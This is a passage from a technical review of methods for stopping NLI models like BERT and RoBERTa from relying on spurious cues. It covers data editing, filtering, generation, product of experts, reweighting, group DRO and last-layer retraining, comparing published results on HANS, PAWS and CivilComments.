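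A better erasure method can't solve this problem by itself. If the core feature is correlated with the cue, a linear probe can use the core feature to predict the cue, so complete linear erasure has to alter the core feature too. Choosing the directions to erase using examples in which the cue is equally common under every label would partly help. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of methods for studying models' internal workings, still lists damage to other concepts and leftover information as confounders of amnesic probing.

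A null result can be misleading if erasing a cue leaves some of the information behind. Elazar and colleagues erased only what a linear probe could read, but a network can also use information in more complicated forms. When they erased part-of-speech information from one of BERT's first seven layers, probes on later layers recovered most of it.

Despite these problems, erasure can test cues that UNMASK can't. Erasure requires examples labelled for the cue but no rule for detecting it, so researchers could apply it to style or topic. UNMASK works only for cues that a line of code can detect, so it would probably miss the imitations of Shakespeare and Hemingway that misled BERT in Zhou and colleagues' experiments.

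Counterfactual edits could also help test whether cues drive the early gains in accuracy. Ravuru and Srivastava tested only fully trained models, but they used the same set of MNLI edits for both models and every seed. The set cost about $7 to generate. Running these edits on copies of BERT saved during the first epoch would show when each cue begins to affect the model's output. If the shift for negation words peaked early and then shrank while accuracy kept rising, that would be evidence that BERT learned the cue first and later relied on it less.

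## Prevention by changing the training data

Pretrained models do better on some challenge sets than models trained from scratch, seemingly because of a few counterexamples in the ordinary training data. Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa for 20 epochs on MNLI or on the question-pair dataset QQP. They tested the MNLI models on HANS and the QQP models on PAWS, a set of question pairs that share their words but often differ in meaning. One pair consists of "Are all dogs smart or can some be dumb?" and the same question with "smart" and "dumb" swapped.

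| Model | MNLI | HANS | QQP | PAWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base from scratch | 67.9% | 49.9% | 83.0% | 40.6% |
| BERT-base | 84.5% | 62.5% | 90.8% | 36.1% |
| BERT-large | 86.2% | 71.4% | 91.3% | 40.1% |
| RoBERTa-base | 87.4% | 74.1% | 91.5% | 42.6% |
| RoBERTa-large | 89.1% | 77.1% | 89.0% | 39.5% |

Pretraining clearly helps on HANS, where always predicting entailment gives 50%, but it barely helps on PAWS.

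To find out why, Tu and colleagues removed increasing numbers of MNLI's non-entailed pairs, starting with those whose hypotheses shared the most words with their premises. Accuracy on HANS fell for every model. Removing the same number of random pairs had no such effect. After the largest removal, apparently 6.4% of the training set or about 25,000 pairs, most of the pretrained models did no better on HANS than models trained from scratch.

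Neither explanation of fast convergence fully accounts for this result. If BERT applied an accessible concept of entailment from the start, losing these pairs should have mattered little, because hundreds of thousands of others teach the same concept. If BERT could only use cues, rare counterexamples shouldn't have helped it much. The network trained from scratch had the same counterexamples and still scored 49.9%. Pretraining seems to make sentence structure accessible enough for BERT to learn to use it from little evidence, though BERT still needs some.

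In experiments by Lovering and colleagues, T5 learned some grammatical rules without counterexamples in its training data. Tu and colleagues' conclusion that pretrained models don't extrapolate to patterns missing from their training data is therefore too strong as a general rule.

The learning curves fit the cue explanation better. BERT-base's accuracy on MNLI levelled off at around epoch 3, while its accuracy on HANS kept rising until about epoch 10. Within MNLI, accuracy on held-out non-entailed pairs with at least 80% overlap also levelled off at around epoch 10, and the training loss on such pairs took more than 15 epochs to get close to zero. So average accuracy levelled off before BERT had learned what it could from the counterexamples. This late improvement may be specific to overlap, because Sagawa and colleagues' long MNLI run barely improved accuracy on the worst negation group.

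### Training on several datasets at once

Tu and colleagues also trained one encoder on several datasets together, with a separate output layer for each. For MNLI they added SNLI, QQP and PAWS, and for QQP they added MNLI, SNLI and HANS.

| Test | Model | One dataset | Several datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| HANS | BERT-base | 62.5% | 68.2% |
| HANS | RoBERTa-base | 74.1% | 72.8% |
| PAWS | BERT-base | 36.1% | 45.9% |
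| PAWS | RoBERTa-base | 42.6% | 51.7% |

Accuracy on MNLI fell by about one point, and accuracy on QQP rose slightly.

The gain on PAWS depended on very few examples. QQP contains 228 question pairs (0.06% of the dataset) that have exactly the same words but aren't paraphrases. When Tu and colleagues removed them, BERT's accuracy on PAWS fell from 45.9% to 38.2%, erasing most of the gain. Removing 228 random pairs instead lowered it only to 44.3%. The extra datasets evidently helped BERT learn from QQP's own counterexamples, though it still got most of PAWS wrong.

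### Adding examples like those in the challenge set

Adding thousands of counterexamples should help more than adding a few hundred. McCoy and colleagues brought BERT close to 100% on HANS by adding 30,000 pairs, but when the pairs covered only some of the templates, the model also learned a new shortcut for passives.

HANS is also very easy to learn directly. Tu and colleagues trained models on 11,990 examples from HANS or the same number from PAWS. All the models quickly reached 100% on HANS, but they had difficulty reaching 90% on PAWS with the full set. HANS's template sentences average 9 words, while PAWS sentences average 21 and have more complex grammar. A perfect score on HANS after training on HANS-like pairs is therefore weak evidence that a model has stopped relying on overlap in ordinary text.

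Testing on a challenge set built differently is more informative. When Tu and colleagues left PAWS out of the combined training for MNLI, BERT's accuracy on HANS fell from 68.2% to 64.6%, so what BERT learned from PAWS may transfer to HANS. But leaving out QQP, an ordinary dataset, lowered accuracy slightly more, and both results varied by several points between runs.

### Editing texts to reverse their labels

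Templates work only for a cue that someone has already identified. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, tried to avoid this requirement by paying crowd workers to edit existing examples. The workers had to change each text so that a different label became correct, while keeping it coherent and making no unnecessary edits. In a film review, they might change "3 stars out of 10" to "8 stars out of 10" and "worst" to "wildest".

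For NLI, workers edited either the premise or the hypothesis. In one example, the premise describes a woman washing dishes while crouching on a river bank. The hypothesis "A woman washes dishes in the river while camping" is neutral, and deleting "while camping" makes it an entailment. Three other workers checked each edited pair, and the researchers discarded about 9% of the data.

These edits weaken cues that nobody has identified. Suppose "horror" appears mostly in unfavourable reviews. A worker who rewrites a review of a horror film to make it favourable has no reason to delete the word, so it appears equally often under both labels. In a linear classifier trained on both the original and edited reviews, "horror" and "romantic" were no longer among the most important words.

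BERT trained on 3,400 reviews scored 85.1% on Amazon product reviews when half of the training reviews were edited and 80.0% when none were. Including the edited reviews also raised its score by about four points on both Twitter posts and Yelp reviews. The NLI results below compare training sets of equal size, with full SNLI added for reference.

| BERT's training data | SNLI | Edited premises | Edited hypotheses |
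|---|---|---|---|
| 8,300 original pairs | 77.8% | 44.6% | 66.1% |
| 1,700 original pairs and 6,600 edits | 73.5% | 64.6% | 69.6% |
| 500,000 original pairs | 90.4% | 54.3% | 74.3% |

Training on edited data raised scores by 20 points on edited premises and lowered them by four on SNLI. But the same kind of workers, following the same instructions, also edited the test pairs, so part of the gain may come from learning how those workers edit. BERT trained on enough ordinary data also did better on edited hypotheses than BERT trained with the edits.

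### How editing can strengthen a cue

A test on MNLI avoids the problem of shared editing habits. Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020), in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, compared RoBERTa trained on the 8,300 pairs that included edits with RoBERTa trained on 8,300 ordinary SNLI pairs. The edited set gave no better accuracy on MNLI. It contained only about 70% as many different four-word sequences as the ordinary set, because an edited sentence repeats most of the original.

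Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, attribute such failures to edits that cover only some of the core features. In their example, the premise is that a lady's two children are eating a pizza. A worker turns the entailed hypothesis "The two children near the lady are eating something" into a contradiction by replacing "eating" with "drinking". Because "two" now appears once under each label, it looks as irrelevant as "horror" does in an edited review, and a simple word-based classifier trained on this pair learns to ignore it. The classifier will then miss the contradiction in a hypothesis with "three children".

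Joshi and He tested this by training RoBERTa on sets of 1,400 pairs, with only one type of edit in each set. The columns show accuracy on test pairs with different types of edit.

| Training data | Replaced words | Inserted words | Negation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SNLI pairs | 75.2% | 74.9% | 69.3% |
| Edits that replace words | **79.7%** | 68.6% | 66.0% |
| Edits that insert words | 67.8% | **79.3%** | 55.0% |

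Each edited set helped with its own type of edit and did worse than ordinary data on the other two. With the training set held at 1,400 pairs, including more types of edit raised accuracy on MNLI, which supports the paper's explanation.

The edits also strengthened familiar cues. Workers who had to create a contradiction often added a negation, as SNLI's original writers had done, so hypotheses with negation words were contradictions more often in the edited data than in the original pairs. Joshi and He tested models on MNLI pairs that contain a negation word but aren't contradictions. Accuracy was 63.3% after training on ordinary pairs and 55.7% after training on edited ones. Huang and colleagues found a similar effect when they appended "and false is not true" to MNLI hypotheses, which doesn't change the label. RoBERTa did worse on these after training on 1,700 original pairs plus 6,600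 edited ones than after training on the original pairs alone.

A stronger pretrained model may also gain less from editing. In Joshi and He's comparison, editing raised BERT's accuracy on MNLI from 59.7% to 60.2% but lowered RoBERTa's from 73.8% to 70.0%. They suggest that RoBERTa can already learn from the varied but rare core features in ordinary data, as we would expect from the results of Tu and colleagues.

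More varied edits might work better. In *NeuroCounterfactuals*, Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022) used a language model to make looser edits with more natural variation. In some sentiment experiments, these edits improved accuracy more than the minimal edits people had written.

### Removing the predictable examples

A dataset can also be made less predictable by deleting examples. AFLite, an algorithm first proposed in *WinoGrande* (2019), does this without a list of cues. Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, applied it to SNLI as follows:

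1. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-large on a random 10% of the pairs and set those pairs aside. They then used the model to compute a vector for each remaining pair.
2. They split the remaining pairs at random, trained a linear classifier on the vectors in one part, and used it to predict the labels in the other. They repeated this with many random splits.
3. They gave each pair a predictability score, the share of these predictions that were right. A pair that the classifiers got right 38 times out of 40 would score 0.95.
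4. They removed the pairs with the highest scores, up to a fixed number and only above a threshold.
5. They repeated steps 2 to 4 until too few pairs passed the threshold or the dataset reached its minimum size.

This cut SNLI from 550,000 pairs to 182,000. The table shows RoBERTa-large's accuracy on the non-entailed HANS pairs.

| Training data | Lexical overlap | Subsequence | Constituent |
|---|---|---|---|
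| All of SNLI | 88.4% | 28.2% | 21.7% |
| Random 182,000 pairs | 56.6% | 19.6% | 13.8% |
| Filtered 182,000 pairs | 94.1% | 46.3% | 38.5% |

The improvement was mostly limited to HANS. Across seven other categories of difficult NLI examples, filtering changed accuracy by between −2.7 and +2.1 points compared with training on all of SNLI.

When Le Bras and colleagues both trained and tested models on filtered data, the best accuracy fell from 92% to 62%, while people still did well. This doesn't show that cues accounted for the 30-point difference, because the vectors came from a model already fine-tuned for NLI, and a linear classifier could probably detect some core features from them too. If pretraining makes a contradiction easy to detect, AFLite removes that pair along with the pairs that are easy to classify from a negation word.

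Filtering may also increase the share of mislabelled examples, because a classifier will often fail to predict a wrong label. But on artificial data, Le Bras and colleagues found that the algorithm removed most of the examples whose labels they had flipped.

### Generating a dataset with weaker cues

Wu, Gardner and colleagues (2022), in *Generating Data to Mitigate Spurious Correlations in Natural Language Inference Datasets*, replaced the removed examples with new ones. They trained GPT-2 to write a premise, a label and a hypothesis, in that order, and to make each hypothesis less probable after a wrong label. They kept only the pairs for which a separate NLI model was confident of the generated label.

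The next step was a filter based on the z-statistics of several features: single words and word pairs, hypothesis length, word overlap, and the predictions of a BERT model given only the hypothesis. The filter builds a new dataset in batches. Before each batch, it finds the features most strongly associated with each label in the data accepted so far, then rejects any new pair that combines one of those features with that label. For example, if "nobody" has become a strong cue for contradiction, the filter rejects further contradictions containing "nobody" but still accepts entailments that contain it.

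At first, the filter rejected about 85% of the generated pairs because GPT-2 had learned SNLI's cues, so Wu and colleagues trained GPT-2 further to avoid the words responsible.

| BERT-base's training data | Pairs | SNLI | SNLI-hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original SNLI | 549,367 | 90.5% | 80.3% |
| Original SNLI plus filtered new pairs | 1,142,475 | 90.7% | 81.8% |
| Filtered SNLI plus filtered new pairs | 927,906 | 88.1% | 82.8% |

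SNLI-hard contains the test pairs left after a hypothesis-only classifier filters out the easy ones. Gains on SNLI-hard are small, but Wu and colleagues report gains of up to 13.3 points on test sets such as HANS that target syntactic cues.

The third row of the table is also relevant to fast convergence because it shows that BERT doesn't need the cues at full strength to do well. After the cues were weakened in the training data, BERT's accuracy on ordinary SNLI fell by only 2.4 points, even though the cues still predicted the labels there. If BERT could learn only cues, its accuracy should have fallen much more. However, the new training set was larger, and other cues may have remained. The study also reports only BERT's final accuracy, not how fast BERT reached it.

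### Counterexamples written by newer language models

*Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (Román Jaimes, 2025) automates the editing of SNLI with gpt-5-mini. It first finds word pairs that predict a label, using local mutual information with the frequency term replaced by its logarithm. For contradiction, the usual version ranks "in the" first, although only 42% of the hypotheses containing it are contradictions. The logarithmic version ranks "nobody is" first, which appears only in contradictions.

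For pairs containing any of the top 20 phrases, gpt-5-mini edited the premise to change the label and left the hypothesis unchanged. In one example, the premise describes two boys jumping on a trampoline, and the hypothesis is "The boys are outside." Adding "inside" to the premise turns the entailment into a contradiction. Because each hypothesis appears with two different labels, no cue within it can predict both. Two language models checked every edit, and Román Jaimes kept only those that both approved.

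The classifier was ELECTRA-Small, a pretrained encoder already fine-tuned on SNLI. It trained for three more epochs on 14,631 edited pairs and their originals, either alone or mixed with an equal number of ordinary SNLI pairs, redrawn each epoch. "Consistency" is the share of cases in which the model labels both the original pair and its edited version correctly.

| Further training | SNLI | Original and edited test pairs | Consistency |
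|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.4% | 81.6% | 63.5% |
| Edited pairs and their originals | 84.1% | 90.4% | 81.0% |
| The same, mixed with ordinary SNLI | 88.4% | 90.3% | 81.0% |

Mixing in ordinary pairs clearly prevented most of the loss on SNLI. The evidence for greater robustness is weaker, because the same pipeline produced both the edited training pairs and the edited test pairs, and Román Jaimes reports no results on an independent challenge set such as HANS.

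The pipeline may also have introduced a new cue. It never prompts gpt-5-mini for a neutral pair, so every premise gpt-5-mini edits is labelled entailment or contradiction, in both the training and test data. A classifier that recognised gpt-5-mini's style could rule out "neutral" and gain accuracy without getting better at comparing the premise with the hypothesis.

The model initially had 81.6% accuracy but only 63.5% consistency. Most of this gap comes from having to get two answers right, since two independent predictions that are each right 81.6% of the time are both right only 66.6% of the time. Román Jaimes instead interprets the gap as a sign that the model was often right for the wrong reasons.

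*CoBA* (2025) suggests that counterexamples generated to correct one model may not work for another. Its method uses a language model to write new texts from altered semantic triples, which are short statements made up of a subject, a relation and an object. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) similarly found that BERT and RoBERTa rely on different cues. They rebalanced existing training examples instead of using edited ones, which raised accuracy on HANS by up to 12.6 points.

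### What each method costs

| Method | Main cost | Must someone know the cue? |
|---|---|---|
| Template examples | Writing the templates | Yes |
| Training on several datasets | Other labelled datasets for related tasks | No |
| Edits by people | About 4 to 5 minutes and $0.65 per edit | No, but the edits must cover the core features |
| AFLite | Two thirds of SNLI | No |
| Generation with z-filtering | About 59 hours on one high-end graphics processor per dataset | Yes, at least the type of feature |
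| Edits by a language model | Fees for writing and checking | No, but Román Jaimes's search finds only word pairs |

Human editing is hard to justify at scale. At the $0.65 per edit that Kaushik and colleagues paid, editing every MNLI training pair once would cost about $255,000, not including any checking. Huang and colleagues point out that if writing a new example takes about as long as editing an old one, there is no obvious reason to pay for edits as training data. They still see value in edits for test sets.

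AFLite needs no new annotation, but it discards labels already paid for. Those labels are useful, since training RoBERTa on a random third of SNLI instead of the full dataset lowered its accuracy on lexical overlap from 88.4% to 56.6%. Filtering a dataset of only a few thousand examples may leave too few to train on. Reweighting avoids this loss by changing how much each example counts during training.

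## Prevention by changing the training procedure

Reweighting and related methods keep the whole dataset and change how the model learns from it. Most use a second model to estimate which examples a model could solve from a cue alone, then reduce how much the main model learns from those examples.

### Product of experts

Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, first train a bias-only model, a deliberately weak classifier that sees only the cues. For word overlap, theirs was a linear classifier with five inputs, such as the share of the hypothesis's words that also appear in the premise. They then train the main model, such as BERT, together with it. For each example, they multiply the two models' probabilities for each label and rescale the products to add up to one:

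*p̂* = softmax(log *p* + log *b*)

*p* and *b* are the probabilities from the main model and the bias-only model. Training computes the loss from *p̂* but updates only the main model's weights. At test time, the main model makes predictions without the bias-only model.

Suppose the main model still gives each of three labels a probability of one third, so that *p̂* equals *b*. The size of the gradient on the correct label's score is one minus that label's probability, which is 0.67 in standard training. If the bias-only model gives the correct label a probability of 0.90, the gradient falls to 0.10, because that model already predicts the answer from the cue. On a counterexample, the bias-only model might give the correct label only 0.05, which would raise the gradient to 0.95.

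In the two-feature example from the theory section, this removes the early phase in which the classifier follows the cue. The cue agrees with 90% of the labels and the core feature with 98%. With a bias-only model trained on the cue, the error at the first step is 0.10 where the cue is right and 0.90 where it is wrong. The average push on the main model's cue weight is 3 × (0.90 × 0.10 − 0.10 × 0.90) = 0, while the push on the core feature's weight is 0.96 × 0.18 = 0.17. The main model therefore follows the core feature from the first step, whereas in standard training it took 116 steps to do so. The cue's weight later falls below zero temporarily, but not far enough to outweigh the core feature. The drawback is that the core feature's weight grows more slowly at first, because its initial push is 0.17 instead of the 0.48 it gets in standard training.

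This calculation assumes that the cue's errors are independent of the core feature's. Clark and colleagues derived their method from a similar assumption and tested what happens when it fails. They added a token to the start of each MNLI hypothesis and another to the end. The start token matched the label 90% of the time when the end token was "0", and was random when the end token was "1". The bias-only model saw only the start token. The main model learned to subtract the bias-only model's guess, so when the end token was "1", it gave the label indicated by the start token an average probability of 22.5%, below the 33% expected from a model that ignores the start token.

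Their remedy, the "learned-mixin", multiplies log *b* by *g*(*x*), a number the main model learns to compute for each example, which controls how much the bias-only model's prediction counts. In the token experiment, this raised accuracy on test examples with random tokens from 71.9% to 75.8%. On some real datasets, however, the main model set *g*(*x*) close to zero and learned the cue itself, so Clark and colleagues added a penalty to discourage this.

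On HANS, the challenge set for word overlap, product of experts raised BERT's accuracy from 62.4% to 67.9%, while its MNLI accuracy fell from 84.2% to 83.0%. The learned-mixin reached 64.0% on HANS, or 66.2% with the penalty. Clark and colleagues noticed large differences between runs, so the ranking of the three methods may not be reliable.

### Reweighting and softer targets

Clark and colleagues also tried a simpler method, reweighting, which multiplies each example's loss by one minus the probability that the bias-only model gives to the correct label. For the two examples above, the gradients become 0.07 and 0.63. The reweighted model scored 69.2% on HANS, higher than any of their combined models, and its accuracy on MNLI was 83.5%.

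Reweighting works badly when the cue only rules a label out. In another token experiment, the start token matched the correct label just 3% of the time, so a model could use it to eliminate one of the three labels. The bias-only model gave the correct label a probability of about 50% on almost every example, so the weights were nearly all the same. Reweighting raised accuracy on examples with random tokens from 68.1% to 70.4%, while product of experts raised it to 77.3%.

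*Less Learn Shortcut*, the 2022 study of words strongly linked to a label, uses those words to calculate how much to reduce an example's weight, so it doesn't need a bias-only model.

Clark and colleagues acknowledge that both approaches effectively shrink the training set, because the main model has little reason to find another way to solve examples that the cue already solves. For example, the sentence about the woman taking no money for her bamboo sticks contains "not", but it is also a good example of a contradiction.

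Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020), in *Mind the Trade-off*, try to avoid this loss with *confidence regularisation*. They keep every example and change the answer the model should aim for:

1. They fine-tune a "teacher" model in the usual way.
2. They train a bias-only model, which gives the correct label of each example a probability β.
3. They soften the teacher's probabilities more when β is high. The usual formula raises each probability to the power 1 − β and rescales the results to add up to one.
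4. They train a new model of the same kind to match the softened probabilities.

Suppose the teacher assigns probabilities of 0.96 to contradiction, 0.03 to neutral and 0.01 to entailment. If β is 0.90, the softened target for contradiction is 0.43. If β is 0.05, the target is 0.95. Contradiction remains the most probable label in both cases, so the new model still learns the answer, but it is trained to be less confident when a cue reveals the answer.

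Utama and colleagues report a gain of seven points on HANS with no loss of in-distribution accuracy. However, a softer target constrains only the model's confidence and not the evidence it uses, so a model could satisfy it by detecting the cue and lowering its confidence.

### Finding counterexamples without naming the cue

A developer must already know about a cue to build a bias-only model for it. Several other methods use an ordinary model's mistakes as a substitute for labelled counterexamples.

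*Just Train Twice* (2021) first trains a model with standard training and some regularisation, then trains a second model, giving more weight to the examples the first one got wrong. In the introduction's invented table, the classifier made 80 mistakes on 1,000 examples, 30 of them on the 50 non-contradictions with a negation word. If each misclassified example counted six times, that group's share of the total weight would rise from 5% to 14%. But the other 50 mistakes would also count six times, including any caused by wrong labels.

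The method still uses some group labels. *Just Train Twice* assumes that they are too expensive to collect for the training set but may be available for a much smaller validation set, where a developer can use them to choose the settings.

Another option is to make the first model weak, so that it can learn little besides cues. Mendelson and Belinkov (2021) compared several versions of this idea in *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*. Sanh and colleagues had proposed using TinyBERT, a much smaller relative of BERT, as the bias-only model. Utama and colleagues had earlier used a full-sized BERT trained on a small part of the data.

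In some of Mendelson and Belinkov's experiments, the small model worked better as the bias-only model than one built from known cues. After training on MNLI, standard BERT averaged 38.9% over five seeds on the non-entailed lexical overlap pairs in HANS. Product of experts raised this to 65.3% with a bias-only model built from overlap features, and to 73.1% with TinyBERT. They trained both bias-only models at the same time as the main model. TinyBERT did not do better on FEVER, the fact-checking dataset. On a test set designed to defeat claim-only classifiers, product of experts scored 61.9% with a claim-only model and 61.4% with TinyBERT.

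Du and colleagues' method, LTGR, uses the shortcut scores described in the section on tracking training, which combine early learning with word statistics. It softens a teacher's probabilities most for the examples with the highest scores, much as confidence regularisation does. Because it relies on those scores, it also has their weaknesses.

All these methods assume that what a model learns first, or what a weak model can learn at all, is the shortcut. Training experiments give this some support for word-overlap cues in question answering, but the assumption can fail in several ways:

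- **The core feature is easier.** Lovering and colleagues found that T5 could learn a grammatical rule without counterexamples when the rule was easier to extract than the cue. The first model's mistakes would then be mostly hard or mislabelled examples.
- **The cue has no exceptions.** If the cue agrees with every training label, a model that follows it makes no mistakes, so the second stage has nothing to correct.
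- **The first model trains for too long.** It may memorise the counterexamples, and then they no longer appear among its mistakes.
- **The model's preferences change.** Jain and colleagues showed that the group a model does better on can switch during training, so the set of mistakes depends on when the first stage ends.

Experiments by Ravuru and Srivastava fit the first of these. *Just Train Twice* raised BERT's accuracy on HANS by 5.8 points but lowered RoBERTa's by 2.0. RoBERTa already classifies many overlapping pairs correctly, so its mistakes are probably a worse guide to where overlap misleads it. The method also reduced accuracy on SNLI, from 80.1% to 75.4% for BERT and from 84.3% to 81.9% for RoBERTa. Ravuru and Srivastava left it out of their tests on toxic comments because BERT got only about 3% of the examples wrong, too few for the second stage to work.

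### Group DRO and last-layer retraining

With group labels for the whole training set, a developer can work on the worst group directly. Sagawa and colleagues' method, group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), minimises the loss of the group with the highest average loss instead of the average over all examples. In practice, it gives each group *g* a weight *q* and updates that weight at every step:

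*q*_g ← *q*_g × exp(η × loss_g), rescaled so that the weights add up to one

With η = 0.01, if one group's loss stays at 1.5 and another's stays at 0.1, the first group's weight relative to the second grows about fourfold in 100 steps. Training shifts towards whichever group has the highest loss and shifts away again once that group improves.

Group DRO can fail when a large model memorises the training set. If the model fits every example, the loss is close to zero in every group, so reweighting the groups has little effect. Nguyen (2022), in *Improved Group Robustness via Classifier Retraining on Independent Splits*, notes that group DRO can overfit small groups and needs strong regularisation. Sagawa and colleagues found that it worked well on MNLI only with early stopping. With early stopping, group DRO reached a worst-group accuracy of 77.7%, compared with 66.0% for standard training,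 while average accuracy fell by a little over one percentage point.

*Last-layer retraining*, which Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson proposed in *Last Layer Re-Training Is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, changes much less of the model. They fine-tune the network in the standard way, then freeze everything except the output layer and retrain that layer on a smaller dataset in which every combination of label and cue is equally common. The cue does not predict the label in this dataset, so retraining does not favor output weights that rely on it.

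The method assumes that the network's vectors already contain the core feature after standard fine-tuning, and that the output layer gives it too little weight. If retraining the output layer's 2,304 weights on a fixed encoder were enough to correct an NLI classifier, the encoder's 110 million weights would already be computing what the task requires. That would support one part of the core-feature explanation of fast convergence, but it wouldn't show whether the encoder acquired the core feature during pretraining or fine-tuning. Retraining the output layer on the original pretrained vectors as a control could distinguish these two possibilities.

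### The same methods on two tasks

Ravuru and Srivastava compared these methods on HANS and on CivilComments, the toxicity dataset where mentions of identity groups can act as cues. They built the bias-only models and most of the balanced groups from cues that UNMASK had found with a language model. The table shows the mean and standard deviation over three seeds. The CivilComments figures are for the lowest accuracy among the 16 combinations of label and identity.

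| Method | HANS, BERT | HANS, RoBERTa | CivilComments, BERT | CivilComments, RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 52.4 ± 1.7 | 74.5 ± 1.4 | 59.0 ± 1.3 | 55.7 ± 0.7 |
| Product of experts | 63.8 ± 4.1 | 78.0 ± 1.1 | 66.0 ± 1.0 | 64.9 ± 1.6 |
| Weighted product of experts | **65.0 ± 4.4** | **78.6 ± 0.6** | 64.7 ± 1.0 | 61.8 ± 0.3 |
| Last-layer retraining | No gain | No gain | **71.8 ± 1.9** | **72.1 ± 0.3** |
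| Retraining all layers on balanced groups | 56.8 ± 3.5 | 76.7 ± 0.7 | 67.0 ± 2.7 | 71.8 ± 1.7 |
| *Just Train Twice* | 58.2 ± 2.1 | 72.5 ± 0.3 | Not run | Not run |
| Erasing the cues (LEACE) | 57.3 ± 4.2 | 71.6 ± 5.4 | 65.4 ± 0.9 | 64.6 ± 0.9 |

The weighted version of product of experts also gives more weight to rare combinations of cue and label. It was the best method on HANS but the weakest on CivilComments. Last-layer retraining did best on CivilComments but didn't help on HANS, and on MNLI's negation groups it reduced BERT's worst-group accuracy from 62.1% to 37.9%.

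Ravuru and Srivastava attribute the reversal to the structure of the shortcuts. In NLI, the cues are patterns of wording spread across all three labels, and an output layer on a frozen encoder can't correct for them. In CivilComments, the cues are mentions of identity concentrated in toxic comments, and the encoder already separates toxic comments from the rest. This explanation fits what HANS requires. To get HANS right, a model has to represent who did what to whom in a form the output layer can use, and standard fine-tuning on MNLI may never produce such a representation.

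Some or all of the 13-point gain on CivilComments may come from balancing the labels rather than the cues. Standard BERT's worst group was toxic comments that mention Christians, so its main failure was missing toxicity. Toxic comments are a minority in the dataset, but making all groups equally common also makes the two labels equally common. A classifier retrained on such data will predict toxicity more often even if it uses identity words exactly as before. *Contrastive Adapters for Foundation Model Group Robustness* (2022) cites earlier work suggesting that balancing the classes alone can improve group robustness. BERT's average accuracy fell from 92.6% to 91.0% after last-layer retraining, as we would expect from such a shift. Balancing only the labels would show how much of the gain comes from the cues.

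Product of experts shows a similar trade-off across the 16 groups. It improved accuracy on the worst group by seven points over standard training but lost accuracy on other groups, so its mean accuracy over the groups was 77.6%, against 77.7% for standard training.

The gains on HANS are also hard to attribute to correcting a particular cue. Ravuru and Srivastava repeated product of experts with a bias-only model that knew only ten single words strongly associated with the labels. Such a model can't detect overlap between two sentences, yet BERT's accuracy on HANS rose to 60.5%, a gain about 70% as large as the one with UNMASK's cues. They ran this comparison with only one seed. If the result holds up, much of the benefit comes from a more general change, perhaps from learning less from easy examples of every kind.

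### Differences between seeds and baselines

Scores vary widely between seeds. On non-entailed lexical overlap pairs, BERT with product of experts scored 51%, 75% and 37% with the three seeds. The 1.2-point difference between the plain and weighted versions on HANS is therefore too small to show which is better, though both clearly beat standard training.

The original version of last-layer retraining, which uses a penalty that sets many of the output layer's weights to zero, was even less stable with BERT. BERT's accuracy on MNLI was 52%, 72% and 80% with the three seeds, while RoBERTa's varied by at most 0.4 points. Ravuru and Srivastava switched to a gentler penalty for their main results.

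Some of the gain also depends on the baseline. Standard BERT scored 52.4% on HANS in the newer study but 62.4% in the older one by Clark and colleagues. The newer study's best corrected BERT scored 65.0%, only slightly better than the uncorrected BERT in the older study.

The length of training may explain part of this difference. Ravuru and Srivastava list batches of 1,024 examples and five epochs for BERT, or about 1,900 steps, compared with roughly 36,800 in Devlin and colleagues' recipe. They also list 2,000 steps of learning-rate warmup, so training may have ended before the learning rate reached its full value. BERT still reached 84.6% on MNLI. Tu and colleagues found that accuracy on HANS keeps rising long after accuracy on MNLI has levelled off, so a short run could easily leave a model with a good MNLI score and an unusually poor HANS score. In that case, longer training might have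 achieved some of the improvement credited to a correction method.

An improved overall score on HANS can also hide a drop in accuracy on entailed pairs. Weighted product of experts raised BERT's accuracy on non-entailed pairs from about 5% to 37%. Since half the pairs are entailed, its overall score of 65.0% implies that accuracy on entailed pairs fell from about 99% to 93%. Ravuru and Srivastava say that accuracy on entailed pairs stayed above 97% for every method except LEACE, but this doesn't match their other figures.

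Last-layer retraining and product of experts reduced BERT's reliance on the cues but didn't remove it. When Ravuru and Srivastava repeated their counterfactual edits on corrected copies of BERT, the average shift in probability was 62% smaller after last-layer retraining and 52% smaller with product of experts. The reduction for product of experts had a standard deviation of 23 percentage points between seeds. They didn't run this test on *Just Train Twice*, LEACE or the weighted version.

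### Cues become easier to read after correction

Mendelson and Belinkov found that teaching a model to ignore a cue made the cue easier to extract from the model's vectors. They trained linear probes to detect cues such as whether the hypothesis is an unbroken run of words from the premise, and measured extractability with the online code described in the section on planted cues. Their score, compression, is the number of bits needed to send the answers without a classifier divided by the number needed with one. A higher score means the cue is easier to extract.

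The table shows results for BERT trained on MNLI, averaged over five seeds. "Focal loss" is a form of reweighting that multiplies the loss by (1 − *b*)^γ, where *b* is the probability the bias-only model gives the correct label. A larger γ gives a stronger correction.

| Training | Compression of the subsequence cue | Accuracy on non-entailed subsequence pairs in HANS |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | 1.9 | – |
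| Standard fine-tuning | 3.2 | 6.5% |
| Product of experts, TinyBERT as weak model | 3.9 | 13.2% |
| Confidence regularisation | 4.3 | 18.4% |
| Focal loss, TinyBERT as weak model | 4.6 | 45.9% |
| Focal loss, both models trained together | 4.7 | 57.6% |

Standard fine-tuning already makes the cue much easier to extract, and each correction method makes it easier still. Increasing γ from 1 to 4 also raised compression, which suggests that the correction itself causes the increase, rather than some other difference between the methods.

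The pattern is less consistent elsewhere. Extractability and robustness were positively correlated in six of the seven combinations of cue and dataset, but some correlations were weak and each covers only six to eight models. The correlation was negative for negation words on MNLI. On SNLI, confidence regularisation improved BERT's accuracy on HANS while making overlap slightly harder to extract than standard fine-tuning did.

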